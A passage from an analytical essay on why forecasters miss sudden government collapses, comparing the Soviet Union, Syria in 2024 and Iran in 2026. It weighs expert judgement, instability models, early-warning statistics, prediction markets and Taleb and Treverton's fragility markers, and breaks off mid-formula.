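The May forecast was good in the sense that it could be scored. It had a date, and it would have been wrong if, a year later, Gorbachev had still been governing from the centre and there had been no coup. Within about seven months, the hardliners had attempted a coup and failed, and the republics had taken power. This record makes it hard to believe that the CIA noticed nothing.

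The defence is weaker for earlier years. Berkowitz says that the five-year horizon of the 1985 estimate ended just before the collapse, but the estimate also covered "the foreseeable future", and it was wrong about that. He also cites a warning of April 1989 that Gorbachev's policies could threaten the stability of the whole system. He calls it a National Intelligence Estimate in the text but a memorandum by CIA analysts in an endnote. Turner's complaint was about the agencies' collective view, and a memorandum from one agency is weaker evidence of that view. But Turner's memory is open to doubt, because in July 1977, when he was already director, the CIA reported that the Soviet economy faced "serious strains in the decade ahead".

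Moynihan charged that the CIA and academic economists had described a failing Soviet economy as healthy. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, checks this against what they wrote between the mid-1960s and about 1985. In the late 1950s the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to catch up quickly, and its director told Congress that Soviet industry might grow by 8 or 9% a year for a decade. But in January 1964 the agency reported that growth had fallen from 6–10% a year in the 1950s to under 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. By 1966 its leading specialist on the subject called the slowdown "a well-known story". Trachtenberg accepts that the CIA probably overestimated the size of the Soviet economy, but he finds little support for the claim that it did so three- or fourfold. Berkowitz notes that the CIA's growth estimates were also too high in the early 1980s,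 at about 2% a year when there was almost no growth.

Trachtenberg makes a strong case that experts saw the Soviet decline, but that does not mean they could have dated the collapse. Anyone who had treated the slowdown of 1966 as a sign of imminent collapse would have been wrong for 25 years. Berkowitz thinks that a more ruthless leader might have held the state together for another 10 or 15 years, and that a more flexible one might have managed a gentler transition. He distinguishes long-range warnings, made five to ten years ahead, from intermediate ones and from those made within the last year. For the last kind, analysts have to name in advance the events that would show the collapse had begun, and then watch for them. The CIA's analysts did this well in 1991, when four months remained.

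The warnings had little effect on policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, did not remember receiving any warning precise enough to act on, and thought any such warning had been "lost in the fog" of daily information. His deputy, Robert Gates, remembered giving the president several. The administration wanted to stand by Gorbachev even if he was likely to fall, because it hoped to complete arms agreements while he was in office and did not trust his rival, Boris Yeltsin. Some officials feared that looking for an alternative would bring on the coup. Better forecasts of the date would probably not have changed the administration's policy, because it disagreed with its critics mainly about what to do.

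### Syria, November to December 2024

By 2024 Assad had survived 13 years of civil war. The front lines had hardly moved since a ceasefire in March 2020, and his government held about two-thirds of the country, including its four largest cities.

Other governments behaved as if Assad had won. The United Arab Emirates reopened its embassy in Damascus in 2018, and the Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023 after suspending it for more than a decade. In July 2024 Italy named an ambassador and joined seven other European Union members in asking the Union to rethink its policy of isolating him. To justify these moves, a diplomat only had to believe that Assad would probably still be in office the following year. That belief was reasonable after nearly five quiet years, but a diplomat could hold it without knowing how Assad's army would respond to an attack.

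On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that ruled much of Idlib province in north-western Syria, attacked government positions together with allied factions. Its fighters entered Aleppo two days later and took Hama on 5 December. Other rebels rose up in the south and advanced on Damascus. The capital fell on 8 December, 11 days after the offensive began, and President Bashar al-Assad flew to Moscow.

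The army defended the approaches to Hama but otherwise did little fighting. Soldiers abandoned their vehicles and changed into civilian clothes, and about 2,000 of them crossed into Iraq. Inflation had left soldiers' pay worth very little. Assad ordered a 50% rise for career soldiers on 4 December, after Aleppo had fallen.

Assad had nearly lost the war in 2015, when his forces were retreating until Russian aircraft joined Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, and other Iran-backed fighters on his side. None of these allies could or would do the same in 2024. Russia was at war in Ukraine and carried out only limited air strikes. Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and much of its command that autumn, and Iran withdrew its personnel as the rebels advanced. The government's survival through 13 years of war showed how it performed with its allies' help, so a planner would have had to discount that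 record heavily once those allies were weakened or occupied elsewhere.

It is less clear which failure came first. Soldiers may have fled because they saw no help was coming. Russian and Iranian officials blamed the army, saying they could not fight a war for troops who would not fight it themselves. Both could be true, since each side had reason to give up when it saw the other doing so.

### Iran in 2026

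Iran's Islamic Republic looked weaker at the start of 2026 than the Shah's government had at the start of 1978. Demonstrations spread across the country in January, and the security forces killed thousands of people to end them. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, and many senior commanders. According to *How Iran Survives Even After Its Top Leaders Are Killed*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, the Israeli prime minister and the American president hoped that removing the leadership would topple or at least cripple the system.

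Under Iran's constitution, an assembly of 88 clerics chooses the supreme leader. A council of three filled in until 8 March, eight days after the strike, when the assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, as ABP Live reports in *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. Officials say 59 members attended and 49 of them voted for him. Azarmehr (2026), in *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, doubts the official account. He is a hostile critic, but the video released in November does show only about 30 clerics, which is inconsistent with that account.

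The system had lost a leader before, when Ruhollah Khomeini died in 1989 without a clear successor. The ruling elite united behind Khamenei even though he lacked Khomeini's popularity. According to Prothom Alo, the institutions Khamenei then built made the state less dependent on any one person. The shock of 1989 was a closer precedent for that of 2026 than anything in Assad's record was for the attack of 2024, although Khomeini died in peacetime and the clerics did not have to meet under bombardment.

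Yeganeh (2026), in *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime*, takes a second reason for the state's survival from the political scientist Robert Pape. Modern war is too complicated to run in detail from the top, so even a dictatorship has to let field commanders act without waiting for approval. Orders from the centre can be short and travel by several routes. Killing the leaders therefore disrupts coordination but need not stop the fighting. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes a chain of command devolved enough to keep firing missiles even if senior commanders die.

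Yeganeh also argues that no internal force was ready to take over. A coup needs support from part of the army and the political elite, and an uprising needs an organised network that can govern afterwards. The Revolutionary Guards, the country's main military force, quarrelled with the civilian government. In March, after President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Gulf states for Iranian attacks, hardliners made him partly back down. But in an interview published by Atlantico as *L'Iran fonctionne désormais sans son guide suprême* (2026), the journalist Emmanuel Razavi says that the Guards' factions unite whenever the regime's survival is at stake. Hossein Taeb, who leads the Basij, a paramilitary force recruited through mosques, kept the squares full of loyalists at night and handed out rifles. He also oversaw nearly 700 executions during the year. The foreign attack seems to have helped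 the government by arousing patriotic feeling a few weeks after the massacres.

At the beginning of December 2026 the Islamic Republic was still in power, but six men, most of them current or former commanders, now took the largest decisions together. Mojtaba Khamenei had not appeared in public since his appointment as supreme leader. He missed even the main funeral ceremonies for his father in July and sent them no written message, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). He did issue a written message to the Basij on 26 November. Pezeshkian said in August that communicating with him was very difficult, and in September that the two had met twice.

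Whether Iran has held therefore depends on which function of the state is being judged. Its forces continued to fight, the police kept order and the electricity stayed on despite damage to power plants. However, the supreme leader's office no longer settles disputes as it did under the elder Khamenei. Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London research institute, told Hindustan Times that there is now "no clear, final arbiter". Foreign ministries can no longer rely on one person to guarantee an agreement, even though a general who feared Iran's missiles would have noticed little change.

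The economy was 10% smaller in the second quarter than a year earlier. By September, an American naval blockade had cut oil exports to about 260,000 barrels a day, roughly a sixth of the pre-war flow. Full-scale fighting had stopped, but the US government was still threatening to resume it.

Observers disagree about what this record implies for the next shock. The scholars Narges Bajoghli and Vali Nasr argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June that the war had forced the state to adapt and left it with new advantages. Mina accepts that the state has been resilient but denies that this amounts to strength, because a government can keep its institutions while losing public trust and relying increasingly on coercion. He adds that many authoritarian systems looked solid until shortly before they fell. There is some evidence for both views. According to Hindustan Times, the six men decide faster and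 negotiate more flexibly than Khamenei did, but they have far less money.

Iran's survival of the strikes should raise a planner's estimate of how robust the state was in February. She should be more cautious about raising her estimate of how well it would survive another attack, because the calculation that raises an institution's estimated robustness after each shock it survives assumes that the shocks leave it unchanged. Iran has spent money, lost commanders and perhaps used up some of its people's patience.

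### What differed between them

| Government | Succession | Loyalty of forces | Outside support | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran 1978–79 (fell) | Plans assumed that the Shah would die in office | Army mostly loyal until the last weeks, but the Shah held it back | The United States backed him and urged restraint | Oil output at a quarter of normal by end of October 1978 |
| Soviet Union 1991 (fell) | Three orderly successions between 1982 and 1985, then a coup | Elite troops did not carry out the plotters' orders | Washington favoured Gorbachev but had few means to help him | Rapid inflation and falling output |
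| Syria 2024 (fell) | No agreed successor outside the Assad family | Most units did not fight | Russia, Iran and Hezbollah gave little help | Very low army pay |
| Iran 2026 (held for nine months) | New leader in eight days, but unseen since | Guards and Basij stayed with the government | Trade through neighbours, closer ties with Russia and China | Oil exports at a sixth of the pre-war level by September |

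The Islamic Republic, in the last row, lost most of its oil income and held, so a lack of money does not always bring a government down. The cause of the loss may matter more than its size. In 1978 Iranian workers cut off the oil themselves, which showed that they had turned against the government, whereas in 2026 a foreign navy cut it off.

Outside support does not distinguish the Islamic Republic, which survived, from the governments that fell either. The Shah fell despite American backing, while the Islamic Republic held even as the United States bombed it. Support seems to have been decisive only in Syria, where the army had already needed rescuing once. An orderly way of replacing leaders was not enough either, since the Soviet Communist Party had one and the state still dissolved.

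The clearest difference is whether armed men obeyed and whether anyone was willing to order them to fire. This explanation is partly circular, because it is easy to call the Guards loyal now that they have stayed. In November 2024, many people would have called Assad's army loyal too. A useful forecast needs evidence of loyalty from before the shock. The massacres of January 2026 provided such evidence by showing that units would fire and that their leaders would tell them to. The shootings of 1963 seemed to provide similar evidence about the Shah, but it proved misleading.

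Four cases can suggest causes like these but cannot establish them. Only one government survived, so anything peculiar to Iran in 2026, including its clerical constitution, fits the pattern equally well. The shocks also differed. Foreign bombs may unite a population that strikes and protests would divide, so the Islamic Republic's survival under bombing is weak evidence of how it would fare against strikes and protests. Its classification as a survivor is also provisional, because the Shah was still in power nine months after the riots in Qom and fell later.

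Comparing a government with its own past removes some of these difficulties, because much about the country stays the same. Assad's army was failing in 2015 and recovered with Russian help, then failed in 2024 when it had very little of that help. The Shah's government put down an uprising in 1963 with Alam in charge, but did not put down the next one without him. Each comparison suggests something a planner could have checked beforehand, such as where the allies' aircraft were or who would have to give the order. But other things had also changed in the nine or 15 years between the events, and two pairs are very few. Learning how often each feature goes with collapse requires counting every government that met a comparable shock, including the many whose survival attracted no attention. Researchers who build statistical models of instability try to do this.

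## Why forecasting methods missed the collapses

The American officials who misjudged the Shah relied on expert judgement. Other methods depend less on any one person's opinion. Statisticians compare many countries at once, ecologists look for signs of strain in repeated measurements, and prediction markets let people bet on outcomes. These methods also have trouble predicting sudden collapse, though not always for the same reason.

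### Expert judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this method on a large scale and published the results in 2005. Over almost 20 years, he asked 284 academics, journalists, economists and intelligence analysts about elections, inflation, wars and other topics. For each question, they rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Most questions settled within one, three or five years. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the total at about 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because it counts each of the three ratings.

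The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicts more of the same. Formal statistical models beat both the average expert and that rule. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues confirm in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, but they reject the popular summary that experts did no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee.

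How the experts thought affected their accuracy more than their qualifications did. Those who explained everything by one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than chance and were more willing to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes, who drew on many sources and doubted themselves more, beat chance and sometimes beat extrapolation. Extrapolation covers several rules, and in a table reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, two that were based on how often events had happened in the recent past scored no better than the hedgehogs.

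A rule that always predicts "more of the same" misses every collapse, but it can still beat most experts because most governments survive most years. The usual scoring method, the Brier score, does little to expose this problem. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of whether Assad would lose power by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave that a 40% chance scored 0.16 because Assad stayed in power, and would have scored 0.36 if Assad had lost it.

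Suppose that two of 100 governments fall in a year. A forecaster who gives every government no chance of falling gets an average score of 0.02, which looks excellent. Giving every government a 2% chance barely improves the score, to 0.0196. A forecaster with real foresight, who gives 30% to the two that fall and 1% to the others, scores about 0.01. These averages differ by about a hundredth of a point at most, although the first forecaster ruled out both collapses. Logarithmic scoring is harsher, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gave no chance to an event that then happened.

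Tetlock also asked some questions closer to sudden collapse. In 1997 he had 34 forecasters, nine of them specialists, judge the chance of 40 secessions and border changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. Nine of the 40 changes had happened by 2022. The specialists' average Brier score was 0.097 and the others' was 0.092 (lower is better), so expertise gave no advantage, although both groups beat the base rate. Their forecasts were too low on average at every horizon, but only the five-year error was too large to be explained by chance. Specialists did better than the others at forecasting which countries would declare nuclear weapons, scoring 0.034 against 0.057. This may be because a weapons programme takes years of partly visible preparation.

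The samples were small, and the answer scale was crude because it ran in steps of 10%. Forecasters were instructed to round any chance nearer to zero than to 10% down to zero, so someone who thought a state had a 4% chance of breaking up had to answer 0%. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero.

### What the tournaments improved

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, won every year. Thousands of volunteers gave it over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. The project trained them in probability, put them in teams, and grouped together the best 2%, the "superforecasters". It then combined the forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The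 combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time.

The project also made people use numbers. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of working, but they wrote that it had "a fair chance of success". President Kennedy reportedly took this to mean better odds. The State Department's forecast of "relatively clear sailing" for the Shah is also too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to assess.

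These results apply mainly to short horizons. The questions covered periods of a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), or up to a year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The best behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people revised their forecasts, and IARPA averaged scores over all the days a question was open, so reacting quickly to news improved them. That skill would help an embassy decide whether to evacuate, but it is less useful to a planner who has to decide months ahead which institution to rely on. In Syria, for example, even a forecaster who revised daily would have had only 11 days to do so.

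### Statistical models and false alarms

The main fault of a list of famous collapses is that it leaves out countries that stayed stable, which a statistical model includes. The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funds. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) identified 141 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003. It counted civil wars, mass killings by governments, and "adverse regime changes", which include Iran's revolution, the break-up of the Soviet Union and democracies that turned into dictatorships. An outbreak began in only about 1.9% of country-years (one country observed for one year).

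For each of 117 outbreaks with usable data, the team picked three stable countries at random from the same region and compared them with the affected country, using data from two years before the outbreak. They tested many variables and kept four: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of an outbreak were over 30 times as high in partial democracies split between uncompromising factions as in full autocracies. Inequality, ethnic diversity and oil dependence did not significantly improve the forecast.

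The model correctly classified about 80% of the outbreaks and 82% of the stable cases, but outbreaks made up a quarter of that sample, far more than in the world at large. In 1,000 country-years with 20 collapses, a model that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case would flag 16 of the collapses and 196 of the 980 quiet years. Only 16 of its 212 alarms, or 7.5%, would be true. For half its alarms to be true, the model would have to be right 98% of the time on both kinds of case, which is the same overall accuracy as never predicting a collapse.

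Goldstone and colleagues' own test gave a similar result. They ranked every eligible country by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weights, and counted the riskiest fifth as alarms. Alarms preceded 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but another 233 alarms were false, so about 7.2% of all alarms were correct.

| Model's rating | Outbreak followed | No outbreak | Share with an outbreak |
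|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |
| All country-years | 21 | 1,225 | 1.7% |

An alarm can be useful even if it is usually false. Here, an alarm raised the estimated risk about fourfold, and the absence of one was very reassuring. A company with a supplier in a flagged country could sensibly arrange a second supplier, but leaving the country after every alarm would be wasteful, since about 13 in 14 alarms were false.

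The test somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the team had chosen the four variables using data that already contained most of those outbreaks. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model predicted best in exactly the period of the test and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, account for only part of the decline. Two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, had similar trouble. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, which is a serious problem for any model that learns its weights from earlier decades.

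The model was not built to predict a collapse that takes weeks. Infant mortality and the type of regime usually change slowly, so a country can stay in the riskiest group for years without any sign of when trouble will come. The team estimated that nearly half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had an outbreak within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Baillie, Howe and colleagues later built two simple models on the Task Force's data, described in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (2021), but these also forecast one and two years ahead.

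The definitions also leave out some cases a planner would care about. The model does not score countries where conflict is already under way, so it would probably have given Syria no rating in 2024. Peaceful transitions to democracy do not count as outbreaks, which excludes the fall of several communist governments in Eastern Europe. The definitions do include many civil wars that the government survived.

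### Early-warning signals

Another approach needs only repeated measurements of one institution. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues pointed out that systems as different as lakes and financial markets may take longer to recover from small disturbances when they are near a tipping point.

A short equation shows why. Let x be the condition of the system and μ its margin of safety, and suppose that x changes at the rate

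dx/dt = μ − x².

The system has a stable state at x = √μ and a point of no return at x = −√μ. If a small disturbance pushes it a distance y from the stable state, that distance shrinks at a rate of about 2√μ · y. The recovery rate, 2√μ, falls from 2 to 0.2 as μ falls from 1 to 0.01, so recovery takes ten times as long. When μ reaches zero, the stable state and the point of no return meet, and the recovery rate is zero.

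An analyst cannot observe μ directly but can look for signs of slow recovery in weekly measurements. As recovery slows, each measurement becomes more like the last, and the swings widen because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. If a fraction a of each deviation remains a week later, the variance of the measurements is 1/(1 − a²) times the variance of the weekly disturbances, or 1.3 times at a = 0.5 and 5.3 times at a = 0.9. For an AI laboratory, the measurement might be its backlog of unfinished safety reviews. If half the extra backlog from a minor disruption used to clear in one week and now takes more than six, the laboratory has probably lost some of its capacity to cope.

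The method gives no warning of a large outside shock. In the equation, the distance between the stable state and the point of no return is 2√μ. When μ is 1, that distance is 2, so a shock of size 3 in the wrong direction destroys the system, even if it recovered quickly from every small disturbance before. The method also fails when the margin disappears within a fortnight, as Assad's may have done, because there is no time to measure a trend.

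Few institutions produce a record long enough to estimate a precisely. The standard error of an estimate from n measurements is roughly √((1 − a²)/n). With 24 monthly figures and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18, so an apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be chance. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 300 months of data.

When a government hides strikes, analysts can't see the disturbances they need to study, and a fragile system can look stable. Smoothing the figures can make a healthy system look close to collapse. If a statistical office publishes 12-month moving averages of purely random numbers, consecutive figures will have a correlation of 11/12, or about 0.92, which analysts could mistake for a warning sign. A planner assessing a single laboratory or ministry will probably learn more from timing its recovery from small disruptions of known size than from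 published figures.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A price of 28 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 28%. The market forecasts well if people with better information trade on it and everyone agrees on what counts as the event.

Neither condition clearly held on 28 February 2026, the day of the strikes on Iran. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated as Markets Bet Against His Iran War* reports that Polymarket traders that morning put the chance of Khamenei being ousted by 31 March at 28%. On Kalshi, a rival market, the chance was 63% by 1 April. One extra day cannot explain a 35-point gap. But the article also describes the Polymarket bets as being about regime change, so the 28% may refer to the fall of the whole regime rather than Khamenei's removal.

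A forecast's score depends on whether it was about Khamenei or the regime, because Khamenei died in the strikes and the Islamic Republic survived. A 28% forecast that he would go earns a poor Brier score of 0.52, provided the contract counted death as removal, whereas a 28% forecast that the regime would fall earns a good 0.08. When Khamenei was probably already dead, Kalshi's traders still saw only a 20% chance that he would be out by the next day, because the news had not reached them.

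Polymarket's 51% for the fall of the regime by the end of the year is closer to what a planner needs, because the shock had already begun. The regime was still in power at the beginning of December. If it lasts out the month, that price will score 0.26, about the same as a 50% forecast, although a single outcome cannot show that 51% was too high, and a few prices from one morning are very little evidence. The odds had jumped after the strikes. Earlier prices were lower and combined the chance of an attack with the conditional failure probability, which is the chance that the regime would fall if attacked.

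### Errors the methods share

Most of these methods weight calm years heavily. Extrapolation does so directly, and the Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers to start from comparable past cases before considering the details of the new one. That is good advice for most questions, but for Assad in 2024 it would have meant starting from almost five quiet years.

Forecasters also depend on what people are willing to say. Experts talk to officials, and traders read the experts. Where honesty is dangerous, many people state views they do not hold, a practice called preference falsification. Averaging many forecasts does not solve this, because it only cancels errors that differ from person to person. If all the forecasters have trusted the same misleading statements, the average will be wrong too.

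Forecasters also habitually try to predict the trigger. In December 2010 a Tunisian fruit seller's protest set off the uprisings that spread across the Arab world in 2011. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that analysts had often reported the pressures behind the uprisings, but that specific triggers "cannot always be known or predicted". Gardner and Tetlock think this understates the difficulty, because the outcome depended on millions of people guessing what the others would do. They compare the problem to earthquakes. Nobody can predict when one will happen, but engineers can design buildings to withstand it. The 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 181 people, while a somewhat larger one in Haiti the year before killed hundreds of thousands. They attribute the difference to how the buildings were constructed.

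Planners still ask for dates. Gardner and Tetlock describe how Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, found during the Second World War that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but "needs them for planning purposes".

Some of the criticism of forecasters is unfair, because a low forecast followed by a collapse is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who gives each of 50 governments a 2% chance of falling should expect one of them to fall, and people will probably remember that forecast more than the other 49. Five or more falls would be much harder to excuse, since at 2% each this would happen only about once in 300 times. That figure assumes that governments fall independently, which the Arab uprisings did not support.

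A single collapse is some evidence against a forecast of low risk, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Suppose that before a collapse, a planner is 95% sure the risk is 2% and thinks there is a 5% chance it is 20%. A collapse is ten times as likely at the higher figure, so if one happens, her confidence in the lower figure should fall to about 66%. Forecasters who gave no number are less able to defend their forecast by saying that unlikely events sometimes happen. That defence also doesn't help analysts whose reasoning no evidence could have disproved, such as the CIA's analysts on the Shah.

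A low forecast can also be correct but measure a different risk from the one a planner needs to know. An analyst in early 2024 might have put the chance of a major offensive against Assad at 5% a year, and the chance that his army would collapse under one at 60%. If nothing else could bring him down, his risk of falling was 3% a year. A diplomat deciding whether to reopen an embassy for a year or two could accept that risk. Over ten years it adds up to 26%, and Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. But an aid agency whose emergency plan relied on the army to keep the roads open during an offensive needed to know the 60% chance that the army would collapse.

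## Examining the structure for weakness

An aid agency can estimate whether an army would collapse under an offensive without predicting when the offensive will come. It can find out whether the soldiers are getting paid and who would give orders if the commander fled. *The Calm Before the Storm* (Taleb and Treverton, *Foreign Affairs*, 2015) proposes that analysts judge whole countries this way. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who teaches risk engineering, uses the analogy of a weak bridge in an interview, *Risk and Robustness* (Kemp, 2014). An engineer can inspect the bridge and strengthen it, so there is little point in predicting which lorry will bring it down.

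### Five markers of a fragile country

Taleb and Treverton name five features that make a country fragile and describe how each one does damage.

Centralised decision-making prevents small failures but makes large ones worse. A strong central government can stop provincial officials from stealing public money, but if it adopts a disastrous reform, the whole country suffers. Centralisation also makes a coup easier, because plotters have only one centre to seize. Greek colonels took over a highly centralised state in 1967. Italy had similar unrest, but it had several centres of power that were far apart. Taleb and Treverton make an exception for armies, which they think need a single command.

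A country with an undiversified economy is vulnerable if it loses one source of income, such as tourism or a single mineral. The danger is greater if large state-backed companies dominate the economy, because they respond slowly when demand falls.

Debt is "perhaps the single most critical source of fragility". A borrower owes the same amount when its income falls, and nervous lenders then ask for their money back, so its losses accelerate, as happened at the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Thin profit margins have a similar effect. Dubai's property companies could not absorb a fall in revenue after the financial crisis, so Dubai needed a rescue from Abu Dhabi.

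A lack of political change lets pressure build up. Where governments alternate, leaders have to respond to discontent, and they leave office before they have filled the state with their friends. Taleb and Treverton count Italy's 14 prime ministerial terms in 25 years as a strength. The changes have to be moderate to help, like those between Britain's main parties.

The last marker is having survived no large shock in about the past two decades. Surviving a shock reveals strength that nobody could have observed otherwise. Taleb and Treverton also claim that countries learn from shocks and become stronger, but this claim needs more evidence than they give. They cite five Asian countries that performed well after the financial crisis of 1997–98. One of the five was Indonesia, where President Suharto fell from power during the crisis after three decades in charge. The country recovered, but anyone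 who had relied on his government would have counted the outcome as a failure.

Taleb and Treverton add that the markers compound, so a country with two is more than twice as endangered as one with a single marker. They present the list as warning signs and accept that no method can show with high confidence that a country is stable.

### The reply

Paul B. Stares, a specialist in conflict prevention, replied a few months later in "Warning Signs" (*China Now*, the May/June 2015 issue of *Foreign Affairs*). He agreed that the five features matter but doubted that they would have distinguished Syria, which had collapsed into civil war, from Lebanon, which had not. According to Syria's central bank, agriculture, industry and retail each produced between 22 and 25% of output before the war, and tourism another 12%. Syria's external debt had fallen sharply in 2005 and stayed low, while Lebanon's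 grew substantially before 2011. Syria's rulers had also survived an uprising in Hama in 1982 and the death of President Hafez al-Assad in 2000.

The point about past shocks is the weakest of these. The Hama uprising happened almost 30 years before the civil war began, and in 2000 power passed from father to son without a fight. But if the central bank's figures are roughly right, Syria clearly showed only two or three of the five markers, and Lebanon showed the one that Taleb and Treverton consider most serious.

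Ukraine is also a difficult case for their argument. They described the former Soviet states as relatively stable because those states had recovered from the Soviet collapse. But Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, had lost power in February 2014, almost a year before their article appeared, and a deadly conflict had followed. Stares pointed out that Ukraine had debts and a centralised government but also a diversified economy and a record of adapting to new leaders. An analyst using the list could therefore have argued that Ukraine was fragile or that it was stable.

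Stares also complained that the categories are too vague to use. Taleb and Treverton put Russia "somewhere between moderately fragile and fragile" but don't say what separates the two. Dozens of countries give some cause for worry, and an official with a limited budget has to rank them. Stares advised officials to give more attention to how much damage each country's collapse would do.

He thought the markers were no better than existing warning methods. *Estimating State Instability*, an article on the CIA's website, reports success rates of about 80% for three such methods. But Goldstone and colleagues' test showed that most of a model's alarms can be false even at that success rate, so the existing methods are a rather low standard.

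### Scoring the calls

Some of the 2015 judgements can be checked against twelve years of events, using the same rule for every country. Under this rule, a country failed if, between January 2015 and the beginning of December 2026, its ruling group lost power to another group by force or its real output fell by at least a quarter. Otherwise it held. A "fragile" judgement is right if the country failed, and a "robust" one is right if it held.

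| Country | Call in 2015 | Outcome by December 2026 | Score with a 2026 deadline | Score with no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Fragile | Failed: economic collapse | Right | Right |
| Saudi Arabia | Fragile, "an easy call" | Held | Wrong | Open |
| Lebanon | Robust so far | Failed: economic collapse | Wrong | Wrong |
| Italy | No signs of fragility | Held | Right | Open |
| Thailand | Robust, perhaps strengthened by crisis | Held | Right | Open |
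| Iran | Could go either way | Held | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

The article's most accurate judgement was about Venezuela. Economics Observatory's *Why did Venezuela's economy collapse?* reports that living standards fell by 74% between 2013 and 2023. Part of that fall came before the article, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected output to shrink by 35% in 2019 alone, according to VOA, the American broadcaster. In November 2026 the government put its foreign debt at 242% of annual output and admitted that it had long been in default (dnoticias.pt's *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia indultos em casos de violência política* (2026)). The political evidence is less clear, because American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 but his vice-president succeeded him.

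Lebanon is Taleb and Treverton's worst misjudgment, because they used it as their main example of strength. The World Bank's *Fragile stabilization fuels growth in Lebanon* (2025) put the fall in output since 2019 at nearly 40%. ANND (2026), a network of Arab civil society organisations, puts the banking system's estimated losses at $72 billion. Lebanon still has a state, and it had elected a president and formed a government before war returned in March 2026, but that would have been little comfort to depositors who needed their savings back. Stares had warned that Lebanon's resilience might not last, because some things break from accumulated stress without a sudden shock. Taleb and Treverton would have seen the same risk if they had applied the debt marker to Lebanon.

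For Saudi Arabia, Italy and Thailand, the table shows only that no qualifying failure has become widely known, which is weaker evidence than a documented outcome. Thailand's result also depends on the starting date. Its army seized power in May 2014, so Thailand would have counted as a failure if the window had opened eight months earlier.

With the deadline, three of the five calls that can be scored are right. Predicting that all five countries would hold would also have scored three out of five, with Saudi Arabia right and Venezuela wrong. Five countries are far too few to show whether the markers work, but these results give no reason to think the markers do better than predicting that every country will hold.

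Taleb and Treverton set no deadline, which makes most of their predictions hard to refute. Without one, a collapse can confirm that a country was fragile or refute a prediction that it was robust, but continued stability settles neither, because a collapse may still come. Authers (2017), in *Saudi Arabia crackdown and persistence of the unforeseen*, reports that Taleb called Saudi Arabia the most fragile nation on earth. That claim is still unsettled nine years later, and so are the warnings about Egypt, Bahrain and China. A deadline would not help with Iran or Greece, because Taleb and Treverton said these countries "could transform into more robust states or lapse into fragility", which covers every outcome.

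Calling a country fragile means expecting it to fail if a shock comes, so a fairer and stricter test would count only countries that had one. Saudi Arabia had at least one relevant shock when the oil price fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2016. The monarchy kept power, which is some evidence against calling the country fragile.

### A number for fragility

A planner can replace words such as "moderately fragile" with a number if she can estimate the harm from shocks of different sizes. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an IMF working paper, give a simple test. Choose a stress x, then a slightly smaller and a slightly larger one, each a distance Δ away. If f is the outcome of each stress, then

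H = [f(x − Δ) + f(x + Δ)] / 2 − f(x).

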